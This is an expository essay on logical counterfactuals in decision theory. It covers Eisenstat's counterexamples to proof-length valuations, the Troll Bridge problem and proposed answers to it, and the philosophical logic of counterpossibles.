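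The values also do not add up as probabilities do. Suppose the shortest contradiction has length N, and two unrelated sentences φ and θ have proofs of length N/2 and N/3. Then φ has a value of about 0.67, "φ and θ" has a value of about 0.55, and "φ and not θ" has a value of at least 0.25. The last two cover the ways φ could be true, but they sum to 0.80 or more instead of 0.67. The sums are approximately right when one of the sentences involved, or its negation, has a proof much shorter than N.

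### A second counterexample

Eisenstat then defeated a version of the proposal that assumes PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, instead of only consistent. Let X be a sentence of arithmetic that takes at least L symbols to prove or refute, even with soundness as an axiom. It might state that some digit of π, far beyond any that we could compute, is even. The programs are:

- **The world U** returns 10 if A() = 1 and X is true, 0 if A() = 1 and X is false, and 5 if A() = 2.
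- **The agent A** returns 1 if PA has a proof of fewer than L symbols that action 1 pays 10, and returns 2 otherwise.

The agent returns 2. If there were a short enough proof that action 1 pays 10, the agent would take action 1, and PA could prove this. X would then follow quickly, but X was chosen so that it does not.

Now assume PA, its soundness, and A() = 1. Given A's code, the agent must have found a proof that action 1 yields 10. Since PA is sound, U() = 10. This argument takes a few lines and doesn't depend on whether X is true. A proof of U() = 0 would have to show that X is false, and there seems to be no quick way to do that. U() = 10 therefore gets a value near 1 even if the digit is odd and action 1 would have yielded 0.

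One person replied that this looks intuitively correct. If the agent takes action 1, something must have led it to do so, and its code allows only a proof that the action yields 10. The same person then doubted this, because reasoning back from an action to the mathematics behind it had broken the original conjecture. One could instead replace the agent's code in the world program with the action itself and see what the program returns. But that would not cover a different program whose choice is linked to the agent's because it checks the same mathematical facts. The person still kept proof length as the best candidate available, because some backward reasoning seems necessary.

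The disagreement seems to be about whether an action's value should reflect what the action is evidence for or what it would cause. An observer who knows the agent's code and sees it take action 1 should infer that X is true. But the agent needs to know what taking action 1 would cause, and taking an action doesn't change a digit of π. The valuation gives the observer's answer in both cases.

Eisenstat thought his example was not deep, because it is easy to produce statements that are hard to evaluate. He was also pessimistic about a related idea that uses proof length as a kind of clock. In this view, someone who goes through proofs in order of length observes a theorem with a proof of length k at time k, and earlier theorems can influence only later ones. He found it absurd that there should be a fact about whether 417 × 596 = 248,532 comes before or after 251 × 622 = 156,122. Another participant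 objected that the clock describes only agents that search in order of length, not mathematics itself.

*Optimal and Causal Counterfactual Worlds* offers a general test for proposals that put statements in a causal order. Two sentences that are clearly counterfactual consequences of each other but lead to different imagined worlds would rule out such proposals, because no order without loops could accommodate them. In *Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals*, a proof is a path through a graph that has a node for every sentence and an edge for every inference step. The paper uses only inference rules that work in both directions, to avoid trouble with loops. But undirected edges cannot separate causes from effects, which Eisenstat's diagnosis suggests a theory has to do.

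### Proof length without probabilities

*Counterfactual Induction* keeps the link between proof length and counterfactuals but gives up the laws of probability. It aims to modify a logical inductor, a market that prices mathematical statements, so that it also prices what happens in impossible situations. Conditional probabilities work poorly for this because a trader can distort them cheaply when the condition is very unlikely.

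The first attempt measures how much sooner a contradiction appears when φ is added to the assumptions S. If deriving a contradiction takes 1,000 symbols from S alone and 50 from S with φ, then φ gets a value of 50/1,000, or 0.05. But when φ has nothing to do with S, adding either φ or not-φ doesn't shorten the proof, so each gets a value of 1, for a total of 2.

The revised version therefore treats a ratio of this kind only as an upper limit, and adds four more conditions:

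- Sentences that simple propositional logic shows to be equivalent, given S, have equal values.
- The values of φ and not-φ add up to 1.
- S itself has a value of 1.
- The value of "φ or ψ" is at most the sum of the values of φ and ψ.

The last condition comes from joining proofs. Joining a refutation of φ to a refutation of ψ gives a refutation of "φ or ψ" that need not be much longer than the two together.

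In ordinary probability, the last condition would be an equation whenever φ and ψ exclude each other, but here it cannot be. Suppose exactly one of four events happens, and every group of one, two or three events has a value of one half. The four groups of three have a total value of 2, but their probabilities add up to 3 under any probability distribution. A trader who bet against all four would therefore always gain 1 from a market that used probabilities as its prices.

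*Counterfactual Induction* reports that the first four of its five conditions can always hold together, but leaves open whether the last is compatible with them. Even if it is, the values depend on the lengths of refutations, so there is no obvious reason why they should avoid Eisenstat's backward step.

### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* retells Eisenstat's first example as a story. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying put. But if it crosses "for a dumb reason", such as an inconsistency in its logic, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. An agent that acts on the best payoff it can prove will prove, by Löb's theorem, that crossing leads to −10, so it stays put.

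Demski does not object to the choice itself. The agent acts only on proofs, and it cannot prove that its own logic is consistent, so it could not have proved that the bridge was safe. What he finds crazy is that the agent is certain of an explosion instead of being unsure. A second version makes the agent's choice look wrong too. Here the agent assigns probabilities, gives probability 1 to whatever it can prove, and takes the action with the higher expected payoff. It also follows the chicken rule: if it gives crossing a probability of 0, it crosses. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule. The agent can then reason as follows:

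1. Suppose I can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, and I cross.
2. I am certain of what I can prove, so I expect less from crossing than from staying.
3. I must therefore have crossed because of the chicken rule.
4. The troll blows up the bridge.
5. So if I can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing does lead to one. By Löb's theorem, I can prove it.

The size of the payoffs hardly matters. Even if the explosion took away only a millionth of a point, the agent wouldn't cross, because it gives the explosion a 100% chance. If it gave the explosion a 50% chance, it would expect about 5 points from crossing. Experience doesn't prevent this failure either. If the troll also punishes exploration, a logical inductor that sometimes explores at random may cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and never choose to cross again.

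A reader objected that the argument depends on details of the agent's code, such as what it does in a tie. Demski answered that one can adjust the troll to match. Another reader thought it sane for the purely logical agent to reason that if it crosses, it must have proved that it is consistent, so it is inconsistent and should not cross. Demski compared this to a chess player who sees that giving up the queen forces checkmate in four moves, but reasons that the move is bad because only poor players give up their queens and poor players would bungle the checkmate.

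He conceded part of this in the discussion that followed. A move that looks foolish for other reasons may well be evidence of foolish moves to come. The mistake arises only when the expected blunders are the sole reason the move looks foolish. The logical agent may have an independent reason to stay put, since it never acts without a proof, but the agent with probabilities could take a calculated risk. This seems right, and it makes the second version the stronger case.

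According to *Troll Bridge*, Eisenstat's problem was originally meant as an argument against counterfactuals based on proof length, which in effect generalise the chicken rule. Every version of the problem relies on some form of that rule, so one possible response is to reject the rule. Demski calls this very severe, because it would let the more common spurious proofs back in unless something else kept them out. He also considers the conclusion that the problem is too hard and that agents will remain vulnerable to this kind of reasoning.

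### Later answers

*Passing Troll Bridge* weakens the link between proof and belief. In a standard logical inductor, a proof that crossing is bad lets traders make enormous safe bets that force the agent to believe it. The modified version limits how much a trader can buy at once. A trader with a large enough starting budget can then keep the price of "crossing succeeds" high whatever anyone proves, so the proof would not stop the agent from crossing, and the Löbian argument fails.

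The agent then appears to cross every time except when it explores. However, the argument relies on an unproved claim that a gambler with much less money and worse odds will almost never catch up. The essay calls its own solution "horribly hacky". In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski adds that there is no principled basis for following proofs so loosely. By the ordinary standards for forming beliefs, an agent should follow proofs more closely, but here doing so leads it to make worse choices.

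His own proposal separates what the agent would expect on learning that it had crossed from what it thinks crossing would bring about. He argues that the two expectations should agree in practice, because anyone whose expectations differ can be led into bets that are certain to lose money. But the agent should not compute the second from the first. Then, even in the imaginary case where it has proved that crossing is bad, it can still expect 10 from crossing and cross safely. Step 2 of the Löbian argument therefore fails, so the agent never proves that crossing is bad, and both expectations can stay at 10.

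This blocks the argument without relying on proof length. The drawback is that in the imaginary case the agent holds an expectation that it can prove wrong, which Demski accepts so that the agent can cross. He had not worked out a concrete theory that would make the two expectations agree in practice and differ only in such cases.

Recent work disagrees on whether backward reasoning is a mistake. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies agents whose policies may depend on one another. When one of these agents considers an action it would never take under its current policy, it infers that it must be in a different universe from the actual one. Eisenstat rejected a similar inference, but here it has a desirable result. Two agents can cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma because each treats its own defection as evidence about the other.

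Philosophers have mostly studied conditionals with impossible "if" clauses without measuring proof length. On one view, all such conditionals are true, including "if Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured". Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, reject this view and divide imagined situations into layers. In some, a fact about the nature of things is different but classical logic still holds, so one can reason that gold with atomic number 50 would still be a metal. In others, classical logic fails and a contradiction no longer implies everything.

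A world in which A() = 1 could belong to the first of these layers, since A() = 1 contradicts arithmetic but not logic alone. The agent could then ask what it would get in that world without every answer being vacuously true. However, Huang and Wen evaluate conditionals using a function that selects the relevant situations, and their logic places only general constraints on this function. In Eisenstat's first example, those constraints do not determine whether the function selects a situation where PA is consistent and action 1 yields 10, or one where PA is inconsistent and action 1 yields 0.
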